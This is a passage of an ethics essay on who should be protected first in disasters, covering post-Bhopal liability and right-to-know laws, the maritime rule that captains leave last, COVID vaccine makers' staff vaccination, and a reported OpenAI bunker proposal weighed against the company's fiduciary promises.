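India's Supreme Court set a stricter rule for later disasters. In December 1985, a Shriram plant in Delhi leaked oleum, a fuming form of sulphuric acid. In the resulting case, *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India* (1987), the court held that an enterprise engaged in a hazardous activity must compensate everyone harmed by an accident, however careful it was. The court called this liability absolute because it allows none of the usual exceptions.

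An English rule of 1868 had already made landowners strictly liable for dangerous things that escaped from their land, unless a stranger or a natural disaster had caused the escape. Union Carbide's theory of sabotage might have served as a defence under that rule, but it would not under the Indian one. The English rule also required the danger to leave the land, which excluded people hurt inside the plant, whereas the Indian court said that the enterprise owed its duty to both its workers and the people living nearby.

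The judges added that larger and more prosperous enterprises should pay more, so that the damages would deter them. When the Supreme Court reviewed the Bhopal settlement in 1991, it treated the new rule as a remark not needed to decide Shriram's case. In 1996, however, it called the rule binding and applied it to chemical plants that had polluted a village's wells. The rule does not settle how far a foreign parent company is liable for its subsidiary, the issue behind Union Carbide's other main defence.

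Liability of this kind compensates people after an accident. In February 1986, before deciding on damages, the same court let Shriram restart its plant on several conditions. One was that the firm put loudspeakers around the site to warn people living nearby and tell them what to do.

### Laws on telling the neighbours

Legislatures soon imposed similar duties on whole industries. India amended its Factories Act in 1987 to make hazardous plants disclose their dangers to workers, the local authority and the public nearby. *Establishing the National Institute for Research in Environmental Health, India* traces this amendment and later rules on emergency planning to Bhopal. Union Carbide's sister plant in West Virginia had several smaller leaks in 1985. The next year the US Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which *Learning from the past to plan for the future*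 describes as partly a response to Bhopal.

The American Act sets a threshold for each of several hundred extremely hazardous substances. For MIC it is 500 pounds, and the tank in Bhopal held more than 90,000. A site above the threshold must notify the state and help a local committee plan for accidents, including how to alert the public. If a dangerous amount escapes, the firm must immediately tell state and local officials what the substance is, how it may affect health and what precautions people should take. Residents can also ask to see which chemicals a site holds. Warnings of a leak still normally reach residents through officials, as under the law that EPA invoked against DuPont.

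European law gives neighbours more. A 1982 directive, named after the Italian town of Seveso, where a chemical plant had released dioxin in 1976, required governments to make sure that people near major hazards knew what to do in an accident. This was two years before Bhopal, so it is hard to argue that such a duty was obvious only in hindsight. A 1988 amendment added that people should get this information without having to ask. The current directive, from 2012, requires that everyone likely to be affected by an accident at one of the most dangerous sites receive clear instructions at least every five years. A site with at least 0.15 tonnes of MIC falls into that category, and about 40 tonnes of gas escaped at Bhopal.

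Under American rules, residents still have to ask for information about a plant's hazards, but people who don't know that a plant is dangerous have no reason to ask. Since the 1990s, EPA has required firms with large stocks of dangerous chemicals to work out a worst-case accident, which is what Ayres and Rohatgi thought Bhopal's planners had most needed to do. The agency tightened these rules in 2024. People living within six miles of a site would be able to request information about its hazards and emergency plans in English and other common local languages, and firms would have to help ensure that a system was in place to warn the public of a release.

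Firms have until May 2027 to meet most of the 2024 requirements. But in March 2025 EPA announced that it would reconsider them, after companies and several states objected to the cost and to the security risk of telling strangers what a site contains. The rules were still in force at the start of 2026, but firms had reason to wait before spending money on them. The security objection has some merit as an argument against publishing the location and size of every tank, but almost none as an argument against telling the people next door which siren means they should shut their windows.

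## Ship crews who must leave last and vaccine makers who were served first

At Bhopal, the workers who handled the gas heard the alarm and got out, while most of their neighbours had no sustained warning. The captain of an Italian passenger ship commits a crime if he leaves before his passengers. Yet during the COVID-19 pandemic, some vaccine makers offered scarce doses to their own staff ahead of people at much higher risk, saying this would keep supplies coming for everyone else.

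### The captain's duty to leave last

Italy's 1942 Navigation Code, available on the state's online database Normattiva, allows a captain to order people to abandon ship only after consulting the deck officers and trying in vain to save the vessel. The captain must then leave last. This rule binds only the captain, and it doesn't put passengers first in everything. If food runs short at sea, the captain must cut rations for both crew and passengers, and the Code gives neither group priority.

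Lardy's *Are Captains Legally Required to be the Last One off the Vessel?* (2022) says that a captain who breaks the rule of leaving last faces up to two years in prison. English and American law have no such rule. CSB Advocates' *Should the Captain Go Down with the Ship?* explains that SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea, makes the captain responsible for everyone on board but does not require him to leave last.

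In practice, the captain often has to stay anyway. Benjamin Maltby, an English lawyer whom Lardy interviewed about yachts, says that captains owe their employer reasonable care in their work, which includes looking after the crew's safety. If crew members are hurt because the captain left too soon, he can end up facing the claim. Michael Moore, an American maritime lawyer, told her that a captain's job in an emergency is to check that everyone else has done theirs, so he will naturally be the last off, though neither lawyer thinks he has to stay aboard and drown.

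Two recent wrecks led to long prison sentences. The cruise ship Costa Concordia hit rocks off the island of Giglio on 13 January 2012 with 3,229 passengers and 1,023 crew on board. Twenty-seven passengers and five crew died. The captain, Francesco Schettino, left before the evacuation was over and refused a coast guard order to go back. He told the court that the ship had turned and he had fallen into a lifeboat.

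Italy's highest court made the conviction of Schettino, the captain of the *Costa Concordia*, final in May 2017 (DW's *Costa Concordia captain goes to prison* (2017)). Only one of his 16 years in prison was for abandoning the ship. Ten were for manslaughter and five for causing the accident, and he got another month for lying to the authorities (The Maritime Executive's *No More Appeals for Schettino*). The judges said he knew people were still aboard and had not taken a radio with him, which they took as proof that he had given up coordinating the rescue (ANSA's *Schettino 'imprudent and negligent'* (2017)). A captain who went ashore with a radio and kept directing the evacuation would still have broken the rule, but he would have done much less harm.

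The South Korean ferry Sewol capsized in April 2014, and 304 people died. Its captain, Lee Joon-seok, had fled without ordering an evacuation. In November 2015 South Korea's Supreme Court upheld his life sentence for murder through wilful negligence, the first such conviction in a maritime case, according to The Maritime Executive's *Sewol Captain's Life Sentence Upheld*. Leaving last would not have been enough, because many of the same passengers would presumably have drowned if Lee had stayed on the bridge until the end but still not ordered an evacuation.

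Fourteen other members of the Sewol's crew received sentences of 18 months to 12 years. Asia Times reports that some avoided homicide charges because they were under Lee's orders. The courts therefore assigned responsibility roughly according to how much control each person had.

### Reasons for the rule

The captain must leave last mainly because he controls the ship. The Italian Code gives him exclusive charge of its movements, and he is the one who must call other ships for help. A passenger can't do either, and usually can't launch a lifeboat. Stefania Rossi, in a chapter of *Penal Systems of the Sea* (Palavera 2024), describes the captain as the highest authority on board and one of the people whom criminal law treats as guarantors of safe navigation.

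The crew also know more than the passengers, who depend on that knowledge. They know the stairs and the alarms, many have had emergency training, and they are likely to learn early how bad things are. A passenger who waits in her cabin for instructions gives up her chance to escape on her own, so the crew owe her those instructions in time.

The rule may help even before the ship sails, because a captain who expects to leave last has a selfish reason to make sure the lifeboats work. Moore says courts allow for mistakes made in an emergency, and that captains often get into trouble because they never practised their drills.

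One objection is that an evacuation could in principle go on without the captain, because the Code passes command to the next deck officer if the captain dies or is absent. That works if the captain hands over properly, but if he slips away, the next officer may not know that command has passed to him, and finding out takes time that the passengers may not have.

The reasons for leaving last apply much less to a waiter or a cook, who has no control over the ship and may know little about its condition. But a waiter knows the way to the boat deck, and passengers will follow someone in uniform. It seems fair to expect him to show people the way, but not to be among the last to leave.

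### How often crews outlive their passengers

The best evidence on how the rule works in practice comes from *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*, by the Swedish economists Elinder and Erixson (2012). They collected passenger and crew lists from 18 disasters between 1852 and 2011, covering more than 15,000 people. Most of the ships came from an almanac's list of notable shipwrecks. They included only disasters that involved at least 100 people, of whom at least 5% survived and at least 5% died. Their main sample leaves out the Titanic and the Lusitania, which other researchers had already studied.

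The survival rates below come from the working-paper version, Elinder and Erixson (2012), in *Every man for himself*.

| Group | Main sample (16 ships) | Titanic |
|---|---|---|
| Crew, including captains | 61.1% | 23.8% |
| Captains alone | 43.8% (7 of 16) | 0% (1 captain) |
| Male passengers | 37.4% | 16.9% |
| Female passengers | 26.7% | 74.6% |
| Children | 15.3% (nine ships) | 51.1% |

In the main sample, 31.9% of passengers survived, about half the rate for crew. Part of this 29-percentage-point gap arises because crews were mostly men and some ships were deadlier than others. Elinder and Erixson therefore compared crew with passengers of the same sex on the same ship, and estimated that being in the crew added 18.7 points to a person's chance of survival. The estimate falls to about 16 points if every ship counts equally, however many people it carried.

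Crew were clearly more likely than passengers to survive on nine of the 18 ships. On most of the other nine, a simple comparison that allows for sex shows no clear difference. Even the Titanic's crew, famous for staying at their posts, did no worse than passengers of the same sex. When the Russian cruise ship Bulgaria sank in 2011, 75% of the crew survived, compared with 34% of the passengers. One exception was the ferry Princess Victoria, which sank in a storm between Scotland and Northern Ireland in 1953. Witnesses said her captain made no attempt to save himself. About 20% of her crew survived, compared with 26% of her passengers. All the women and children died, some of them after waves smashed their lifeboat against the hull.

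Elinder and Erixson's figures show who survived shipwrecks but not who left first, so their conclusion that people behave as if it is every man for himself is too strong for crews. Someone has to handle each lifeboat, and a sailor who gets into the first one may be doing his job. Crew members who help passengers for half an hour may also survive more often than those passengers because they are fit and know the way out.

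The study also includes only ships on which at least 5% of the people on board died. This leaves out successful evacuations and selects the ones where crews are most likely to have failed in their duty. The cut-off excludes the Costa Concordia, for example, where fewer than 1% of those on board died. The study does show that passengers can't count on the crew dying first when many people are going to die, but it can't show how often crews break the rule overall.

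The evidence on captains is even weaker. Elinder and Erixson say that captains survived at a significantly higher rate than passengers, but there were only 16 captains. If each had had the average passenger's 31.9% chance of survival, seven or more would still have survived about 22% of the time. A captain can also survive after leaving last. Captain Markov of the Soviet liner Admiral Nakhimov survived its sinking in 1986 and received a 15-year prison sentence for misconduct, but he had been in his cabin when another ship was about to ram the liner. His survival alone doesn't show when he left the ship.

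A captain's orders may affect who survives. After allowing for several other features of each disaster, Elinder and Erixson estimated that an order to save women and children first improved women's survival, relative to men's, by 9.6 percentage points. This estimate is shaky because only three ships in the main sample had such an order. The captains of the Birkenhead, a British troopship, and the Arctic, an American steamer, both gave the order. Every woman on the Birkenhead survived, though few of those aboard were women, while every woman on the Arctic died.

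The crew-last rule still serves a purpose, because crew members start with large advantages and would probably keep all of them without it. But it asks frightened people to act against their own interest, so it needs support from drills, clear orders and enough lifeboats, and perhaps from the prospect of prison.

### Three ways to vaccinate the staff

On 29 December 2020 Moderna (2020) announced that it was offering its COVID-19 vaccine to its workers, contractors and board members in the United States, and to adults who lived with them. The country's drug regulator had authorised the vaccine for emergency use earlier that month. Moderna explained that its workers were doing essential work in developing, making and delivering the vaccine, and that an infection in someone's household could keep that person away from work. The programme was voluntary, confidential and free, and Moderna told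 the health authorities about it in advance.

At that point the government recommended vaccinating health care workers and residents of long-term care homes first, and most other Americans had to wait. The CNN report *Some think Moderna VIPS may cut the line*, published by KTVZ, put Moderna's workforce at about 1,200.

Pfizer, whose vaccine was the only other one authorised in the United States, told CNN that it would vaccinate groups of employees as they became eligible under the government's guidelines. It expected manufacturing workers to be first and had no plans to put executives or directors ahead of people at higher risk. Its chief executive, Albert Bourla, said he didn't want anyone to see him "cutting the line". Pfizer and Moderna both argued that their production workers were essential, but they differed over who should decide when those workers got the vaccine and whether to include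 everyone else. According to Pink Sheet's *Moderna Implements More Expansive Employee COVID-19 Vaccination Program Than Pfizer*, Moderna's plan might help to keep the business running but could also invite criticism.

The Chinese company Sinovac had moved much earlier. In September 2020 its chief executive, Yin Weidong, said that about 90% of its employees and their families had taken its vaccine, which was still in final trials. *A Chinese vaccine maker is injecting employees and their families* (McGregor, 2020) puts the number of workers at up to 3,000. They received it under a government emergency programme, for which officials had named groups including medical staff and border inspectors. Yin's reason was the same as Moderna's second, that an outbreak could disrupt production. He and his family also took the vaccine, and he said the company had warned people about possible reactions,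 which were rare (Murphy, 2020, *Sinovac Gives Its Covid-19 Vaccine to Thousands of Employees*).

None of these firms had created the virus, so they were rescuers deciding whom to help first, unlike a firm that shelters its staff from its own product. That gave them more freedom to choose, but their directors were among those who stood to gain from the decision.

### Whether Moderna's doses were separate

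Moderna said the doses for its staff were a very small quantity, "separate and distinct" from those it had promised to the US government. If each of its 1,200 employees lived with one other adult and everyone accepted, the company would need 4,800 doses to give them two each, plus some for contractors and directors. By then the states had received over 12 million doses of the two vaccines, about 2,500 times as many as those 4,800. None of the experts CNN interviewed thought the staff doses would affect the public's supply.

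Moderna had an even better argument in the last week of December, though it does not seem to have used it. The states had given people only about 2.6 million of those 12 million doses. If the states could not yet use the doses they had, a few thousand more would not have protected anyone sooner.

But that could not last, and afterward it would matter little which contract a dose came under. Moderna could have offered the extra doses to a nursing home or to Massachusetts, where it is headquartered. CBS News' *Moderna Makes Coronavirus Vaccine Available To Its Employees* reported that the state expected an initial 120,000 doses, so 4,800 more would have raised its supply by 4%. Moderna's statement shows that the company kept its promise to the government, but not that nobody else needed the doses.

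Whether the number of doses is small also depends on the size of the firm. Pfizer had almost 90,000 employees worldwide. Offering two doses to each of them and to one other adult at home would have taken about 360,000 doses, equal to 3% of what all the states had received. If hospitals' suppliers, delivery companies and vial makers had each kept a small quantity for their staff and families, the total would no longer have been small. Nancy Berlinger of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, told CNN that the more people use their access to jump the queue, the slower the queue moves for others.

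### Who keeps the factory running

The best argument for vaccinating a vaccine maker's staff first is that their work protects everyone else. This argument can be checked for each person on the list. Vaccinating a worker prevents deaths both by protecting the worker and by keeping production going. The argument holds for that worker only if the dose would prevent more deaths in these two ways combined than it would in a nursing home.

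An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose that vaccinating a care-home resident early spares her a 1 in 200 chance of dying, or 0.005 expected deaths, while a typical employee or spouse faces a chance of only 1 in 20,000. A factory stoppage would delay enough vaccinations to cause ten deaths. Vaccinating an employee has a 4% chance of preventing an absence. Vaccinating a spouse has a 2% chance, because half of the spouse's infections would keep the employee at home.

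| Person vaccinated | Chance of preventing an absence | Chance that the absence would stop production | Deaths prevented by avoiding a stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist nobody can replace | 4% | 1 in 10 | 0.04 |
| The specialist's spouse | 2% | 1 in 10 | 0.02 |
| Operator with a trained replacement | 4% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0004 |
| The operator's spouse | 2% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0002 |
| Director who works from home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

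On these assumptions, vaccinating the specialist prevents eight times as many deaths as vaccinating the resident, while vaccinating the operator prevents less than a tenth as many as vaccinating the resident. Vaccinating a specialist's spouse also prevents more deaths than vaccinating an ordinary operator, even though including spouses looks like the least defensible part of Moderna's plan. These differences depend on whether anyone else can do the worker's job.

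If 50 of the 1,200 employees were specialists and the rest were like the operator, vaccinating all 1,200 and their spouses would prevent just under four deaths. Giving the same doses to 2,400 care-home residents would prevent 12. But vaccinating only Moderna's 50 specialists and their spouses would prevent about three deaths, compared with 0.5 if the same doses went to residents. The continuity argument therefore supports vaccinating a short list of specialists much better than it supports offering the vaccine to the whole company.

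Real figures could change these results. A new factory with few trained staff may have many people it can't spare, and an outbreak can sicken an operator and their replacement at the same time, which makes ordinary operators more important than the table suggests. A firm can also protect production without using vaccine, by training more replacements, keeping shifts apart, or paying for a hotel room when a worker's husband falls ill. If it hasn't taken these steps, there is reason to doubt its claim that production is in danger.

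Berlinger agreed that vaccine manufacturing was essential, but pointed out that working in an essential industry is not the same as being at high risk. She is right about people who can work from home. But the case for vaccinating production-line workers early rests mainly on what would happen to other people if those workers were absent, not on the workers' own risk. Governments already accept this kind of reason when they put health care workers near the front of the line partly because patients need them.

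No version of the argument justifies an early dose for a director who attends meetings by video. William Moss, who runs a vaccine centre at Johns Hopkins University, objected to giving board members priority but did not object to giving it to the employees making the vaccine. A director who is old or ill may have a strong claim to an early dose, but so does anyone else of the same age and health, and the director should make that claim through the public queue.

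Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist and an unpaid adviser to Moderna, suspected that the company was really acting out of gratitude to the people who had developed the vaccine. He understood the wish but disagreed with it. Gratitude is a decent motive, and Moderna owed its scientists a lot, but it could have thanked them with money, which wouldn't have taken a dose from anyone. If the vaccine was to be the reward, the volunteers who let the company test it on them had at least as good a claim as the board.

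Moderna also had a special obligation to make work safe for its factory staff, who could not do their jobs from home. That obligation is a reason to provide masks, testing and good ventilation before offering them scarce vaccine, and it doesn't extend to directors working from home.

The crew-last rule and the case for vaccinating specialists first both rest on the idea that people whose work protects others should be in a position to do it. A captain therefore has to stay on the ship, while a vaccine specialist has to stay healthy. For the same reason, a sailor may board a lifeboat early if it needs someone to row it.

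A captain who overestimates how much his passengers need him may die as a result, while a vaccine company that overestimates how much the public needs its staff gets them vaccinated earlier. Outsiders therefore have more reason to check the company's claim. Pfizer left the timing to public guidelines, while Moderna told the authorities about a decision it had already made. A public health agency could have asked each firm for a list of essential staff and approved it within days.

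### When going first is a risk

Going first was a privilege for Moderna's staff, who were offered a vaccine that had finished its main trials and that millions of people wanted. Sinovac's staff took theirs before anyone knew how well it worked or whether it had rare side effects. If it had turned out to be harmful, they would have been the first to suffer, and the public would have benefited from waiting.

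That alone doesn't mean they took the risk on other people's behalf. Whether they did depends on how much other people learned from it. Final trials compare volunteers who get the vaccine with volunteers who don't, tens of thousands in all. The staff programme was outside the trials and had no comparison group, so it could show very little about whether the vaccine prevented COVID. It was not much better at finding rare harms. If a vaccine causes a serious reaction in 1 in 10,000 people, there is only about a 26% chance of seeing even one case among 3,000.

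Early use can even make it harder to gather evidence. Anthony Fauci, then head of the US infectious disease institute, warned in August 2020 that releasing one vaccine too soon could make it difficult to recruit people for trials of others. Sinovac might have produced more useful evidence by enrolling its staff in a placebo-controlled trial, but those given a placebo would have been unprotected, which would have defeated the aim of keeping the factory open. Employees also may not feel free to refuse to join a trial of their employer's product or to report problems with it.

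The same worry applies to the staff programme. Yin said it was voluntary, and he took the vaccine himself, which suggests he believed in it. But refusing may take some courage when the chief executive and nine in ten colleagues have had the injection. The 90% uptake could reflect confidence in the vaccine, fear of the virus or concern about one's job, and the figure doesn't show which. The consent would have been more convincing if the programme had used independent doctors and promised that managers would never see who had refused.

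Someone can also go first to reassure others. Bourla said that he would take Pfizer's vaccine early only if this would increase public confidence in its safety, and that no other executives would join him. Vaccinating one well-known person takes two doses and might persuade thousands of hesitant people. This reason can't justify Moderna's offer to its board, because participation was confidential and so couldn't reassure the public.

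## The bunker proposed for OpenAI's scientists

Moderna and Sinovac protected their staff from a virus neither company had created. In the summer of 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, talked about protecting the company's scientists from a danger their own work would create. The journalist Karen Hao reports this in *Empire of AI* (2025), for which she interviewed about 90 current and former OpenAI employees.

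According to the extract from Hao in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, Sutskever was speaking to a group of new researchers when he began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". A researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," Sutskever replied. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In Hao's paraphrase, the core scientists working on AGI would need protection because governments around the world would badly want such a powerful technology. Sutskever added that nobody would have to enter the bunker.

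One researcher at the meeting described the exchange to Hao, and two other people told her that Sutskever commonly mentioned such a bunker. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI’s Top Scientist Wanted to “Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI”* places those two at the meeting as well, but Hao does not. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) reports that neither OpenAI nor Sutskever answered a request for comment sent outside normal hours. Hao later told Big Think that OpenAI had not responded to the book. That silence proves little, since companies often ignore books they dislike. There is good evidence that Sutskever talked about a bunker more than once, but weaker evidence of his exact words and how seriously he meant them. The bunker could have been a running joke about a real worry.

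There is no public evidence that OpenAI built or started planning a bunker, and Sutskever left the company in 2024. The BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping* points out that it isn't clear whom he meant by "we".

### Governments or the AI itself

The only purpose Hao gives for the bunker is to protect scientists whose work governments would covet. Some journalists instead took it to be a shelter from the AI. NDTV described it as protection from an end-of-the-world "rapture" that AGI would trigger, and the BBC took it as a sign that people building AI are deeply afraid of what it could do. The word "rapture" comes from the researcher who described the exchange, who told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed AGI would literally bring one about. But in Hao's text the researcher doesn't connect the rapture with the bunker.

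That purpose also makes more practical sense. Thick walls might help against kidnappers or bombs, but an AI that could defeat the rest of humanity could presumably deal with a bunker too. But Sutskever was worried about AI and by then was spending half his time on its safety, so he may have had both dangers in mind.

It matters morally which danger he meant. If governments would target the scientists in particular, a shelter would protect people in more danger than everyone else, much as a bank protects its cashiers. If the AI would threaten everybody, the firm would be planning to release something that might kill the public while arranging for its own people to survive. The difference is smaller than it looks, because governments willing to attack a laboratory might also go to war over what it had made, killing many people outside it.

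### OpenAI's stated duty to humanity

OpenAI declared in its 2018 Charter that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary must put another person's interests before their own. OpenAI also promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees that could compromise broad benefit. Places in a bunker could create such a conflict, because the employees deciding whether AGI was safe to release would have less to fear from a mistake.

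The Charter was still on OpenAI's website with this wording in June 2026, but the company now tends to describe its aims differently. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity and lists five principles, including democratisation and resilience, but does not mention the Charter or a fiduciary duty. In June, OpenAI (2026) said the same five principles guide its work. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to be open about when and why its operating principles change, so it would have been useful for him to say whether the Charter's fiduciary duty still applies.

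Gioino (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company. Its Charter still commits it to doing the research needed to make AGI safe.

### Reasons to protect the scientists first

An employer has to make work reasonably safe, and OpenAI would have an extra reason to protect these employees, because governments would target them for knowledge they had gained by working there. Even voluntarists could accept this duty, since it rests on a contract and on the firm's role in endangering them.

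Samuel Scheffler goes further, arguing that people who have good reason to value a relationship for its own sake have reason to give each other's needs special weight. His argument fits colleagues who have worked closely for years better than it fits a company and the new hires Sutskever was addressing. Critics of associative duties, which are duties that come from belonging to a group, would question whether even long-time colleagues have such duties to each other. A. John Simmons, writing about duties to one's country, argued that feeling bound to a group does not show that one is actually bound.

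Recent events make it more plausible that AI companies' staff could become targets. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and, less than an hour later, threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged*, 2026). The district attorney said the attack had also endangered "those who work for his company" (Bloomberg, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026). The accused has pleaded not guilty. San Francisco police have also responded to several threats against employees of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic (Ellis, Elinson and Li, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, 2026). One man allegedly threatened to skin the children of Anthropic's staff.

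These threats came from individuals, whereas Sutskever was reportedly worried about governments. The threats justify guards, locked lobbies and home security, which take little or nothing from anyone else, but they are a weak argument for a bunker. A private bunker would not be much use against a government either, because the company's own government could send police with a warrant and a foreign one would find all the core scientists in one place.

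The best argument for sheltering the scientists is that other people might need them. If a system went wrong or a government stole it, the people who built it might be the only ones who could disable it or explain what it could do. But this would only justify a bunker from which they could reach the system and talk to the authorities, and they would have a duty to do both. Sutskever reportedly said that going in would be optional, which sounds more like a benefit for employees than a duty.

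These arguments would also admit different people to the bunker. An employer's duty to its staff covers the cooks and cleaners. The danger from governments covers anyone whose knowledge they want, which would include Sutskever after he left, and perhaps scientists' families, through whom a government could pressure them. The need for skills covers anyone who could help contain the system, even if they work for a rival. A shelter only for OpenAI's core scientists would leave out people with equally good claims on each of these grounds.

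### Loyalty to staff and danger to everyone else

Loyalty can be a reason to protect some people first once a danger exists, but it can't justify creating the danger. A father may carry his own daughter out of a burning building before going back for other people's children, but he may not set the fire just because he knows she sleeps next to the exit.

OpenAI could reply that it would be releasing AGI for everyone's benefit and that the bunker was a separate matter. This reply is fair if the release would be justified without the bunker. One test is whether the company would still release AGI if its scientists had to face the same risk as everyone else. If it would, the bunker is an extra precaution for people in unusual danger. If it wouldn't, the company is imposing a risk on the public that it considers too high for its own people.

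Robert Goodin, another critic of associative duties, argued in 1988 that special duties are mostly general duties that we divide up so that they are carried out better. A beach has a lifeguard because a hundred bathers swimming out to the same drowning man would get in each other's way. On this view, a firm should look after its staff because it is well placed to do so. But it is also better placed than anyone else to control its product, so by the same reasoning it has a special responsibility to protect everyone the product endangers.

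Outsiders could also raise an unusually strong version of Scheffler's distributive objection. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) reports that current and former employees and investors other than Microsoft hold about 47% of OpenAI's for-profit company. Employees with shares would get both a profit from releasing AGI and a place to hide if the release went badly, while many outsiders would get neither.

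### How a shelter could affect the decision to release

People who are shielded from a risk may accept more of it. Suppose a director cares only about her own gain and survival, and would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a catastrophe in order to release AGI. If a bunker would save her nine times out of ten, she would face the same personal risk when the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 100. The bunker therefore makes her willing to impose ten times as much danger on everyone outside. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the expected deaths she would accept rise from 1,000 to 10,000.

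Few directors are that selfish. Suppose instead that she minds the deaths of all the strangers, taken together, as much as her own. Without the bunker, a catastrophe is twice as bad for her as it was for the selfish director, so she accepts only a 1 in 2,000 chance of it. With the bunker, her own likely death counts for a tenth of what it did, while her concern for the strangers stays the same. The total falls from 2 to 1.1, so she accepts a chance of about 1 in 1,100, which nearly doubles the danger to the public. How much a bunker raises the danger therefore depends on how far the people in charge were holding back out of fear for their own lives.

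Sutskever was on the board, so he could have made decisions for the company and also had a place in the bunker. Private refuges can create the same problem. The BBC reports that Altman once speculated about joining the investor Peter Thiel at a remote property in New Zealand in a global disaster. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, has claimed that about half of the super-wealthy have some form of "apocalypse insurance".

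Protection could also improve decisions. A scientist whom a foreign government can kidnap or threaten may hand over a dangerous model, and good protection would let them refuse. But this is a reason to protect decision-makers from coercion, not from the consequences of their decisions. Bodyguards can protect scientists from coercion while leaving them mostly exposed to those consequences.

### Warning, delay and restraint

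A firm that plans a shelter has foreseen serious danger, as DuPont had when it moved women away from C8, and should first consider how to protect everyone. Suppose a crisis would kill a firm's 200 core scientists and a million other people. The firm could spend $100 million either on a bunker that would save all the scientists or on measures that would cut the chance of the crisis from 2% to 1.9%. The bunker would prevent four expected deaths (200 × 0.02), while the other measures would prevent about 1,000 (0.001 × 1,000,200). The bunker would be the better use of the money only if the firm thought its preventive measures would barely reduce the risk.

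Warning people is easier than either. In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Altman and Sutskever both signed a public one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But people can't do much with such a general warning. If OpenAI expected governments to target its staff, it knew something more specific that lawmakers, the police and people living near its offices could have used.

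A firm gives up much more by delaying or holding back, but OpenAI has accepted both in principle. It promised in its Charter that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also propose that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same name, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

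That is harsh, but the proposal won't restrain anyone until somebody decides what counts as sufficient and who judges it. The bunker suggests a minimum standard, which is that safeguards are not sufficient if a developer's staff would need a shelter from the system they are about to release. A shelter from governments is a harder case, because the system itself might work perfectly. Even then, the developer could delay the release until it had made the system hard to steal or the main governments had agreed on how to control it.

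The usual objection to waiting is that a less careful rival would release AGI first. OpenAI's delay might then protect nobody, and its scientists might need shelter from a danger someone else had created. This is a serious objection to one firm stopping alone for years, but not to a short delay by a firm with a long lead, and it doesn't apply to warning people. Every developer can make the same objection about its rivals, which is a reason to want agreements between them.

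### Announcing the plan to those left outside

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for policies that affect other people's rights. If a policy would fail once those people knew about it, because they would rightly resist it, it is unjust.

OpenAI could announce that it was protecting its scientists from kidnappers. Neighbours might dislike living near a target, but most people would have no reason to object. The company could keep the address secret, just as the police can admit to protecting witnesses without saying where they live. OpenAI would find it much harder to announce that it was about to release something that might kill a great many people and had built a shelter for its scientists. People without a place in the shelter would try to stop the release, so the plan could go ahead only if they didn't know about it.

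Sutskever was open with the new researchers about the bunker, but they might have had places in it themselves, so this doesn't show that he could have told everyone else.

A bunker also depends on people who may not have a place in it. The BBC cites a report that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta also develops AI, made carpenters and electricians sign agreements not to discuss the underground shelter at his estate in Hawaii. Zuckerberg denies that it is a doomsday bunker and compares it to a basement. A private person can reasonably keep his house plans secret, so secrecy alone doesn't mean the shelter fails Kant's test. Another billionaire's former bodyguard told the BBC's reporter that, in a real disaster, the security team's first priority would be to eliminate their boss and take his bunker. A firm that sheltered only its core scientists could face the same risk from its own guards.

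A plan can pass Kant's test and still be unjust. Kant recognised that someone too powerful to fear resistance can announce an unjust plan openly, and so could a company that nobody can stop. Announcing the bunker might also cause harm if governments concluded that AGI was close and rushed to seize it. But the announcement would also be a warning that people believed. In Bhopal, residents gave more weight to the state's preparations for an evacuation than to its assurances that they were safe.

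### Treating developers as fiduciaries

OpenAI calls its duty to humanity "fiduciary", a word with a demanding meaning in law. Latsonas illustrates that meaning with *Meinhard v. Salmon*, another of Judge Cardozo's cases. Meinhard and Salmon were partners in a New York property venture. As their lease was ending, the landlord offered Salmon a more valuable deal, which he took without telling Meinhard. The court held that Salmon should have disclosed the opportunity and let Meinhard share in it, because it arose from their partnership. OpenAI's scientists would learn of a coming danger through work they were supposed to be doing for humanity. If they used that knowledge only to save themselves, they would be treating humanity much as Salmon treated Meinhard.

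Latsonas doubts that such a broad duty can bind the company. Since October 2025 OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit. Delaware law doesn't require them to put either first, and its courts haven't defined the balance. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove directors and has a decisive role in safety decisions. State attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcement. Shareholders can also sue directors who ignore the public benefit, but some shareholders are employees who might have a place in the bunker.

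Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, proposes a narrower duty that developers would owe to long-term users of AI assistants. The developer controls how the assistant behaves and what it remembers, while users come to rely on it and cannot check whether it is serving them. Lange argues that the developer becomes a fiduciary by designing an assistant that appears to act for the user and so invites the user's trust, not simply by having this power. It then owes the user loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Lange does not count employment as a fiduciary relationship, although employers also have a lot of power over their staff, so a developer could owe fiduciary loyalty to people who have long confided in its chatbot but not to the scientists who built it.

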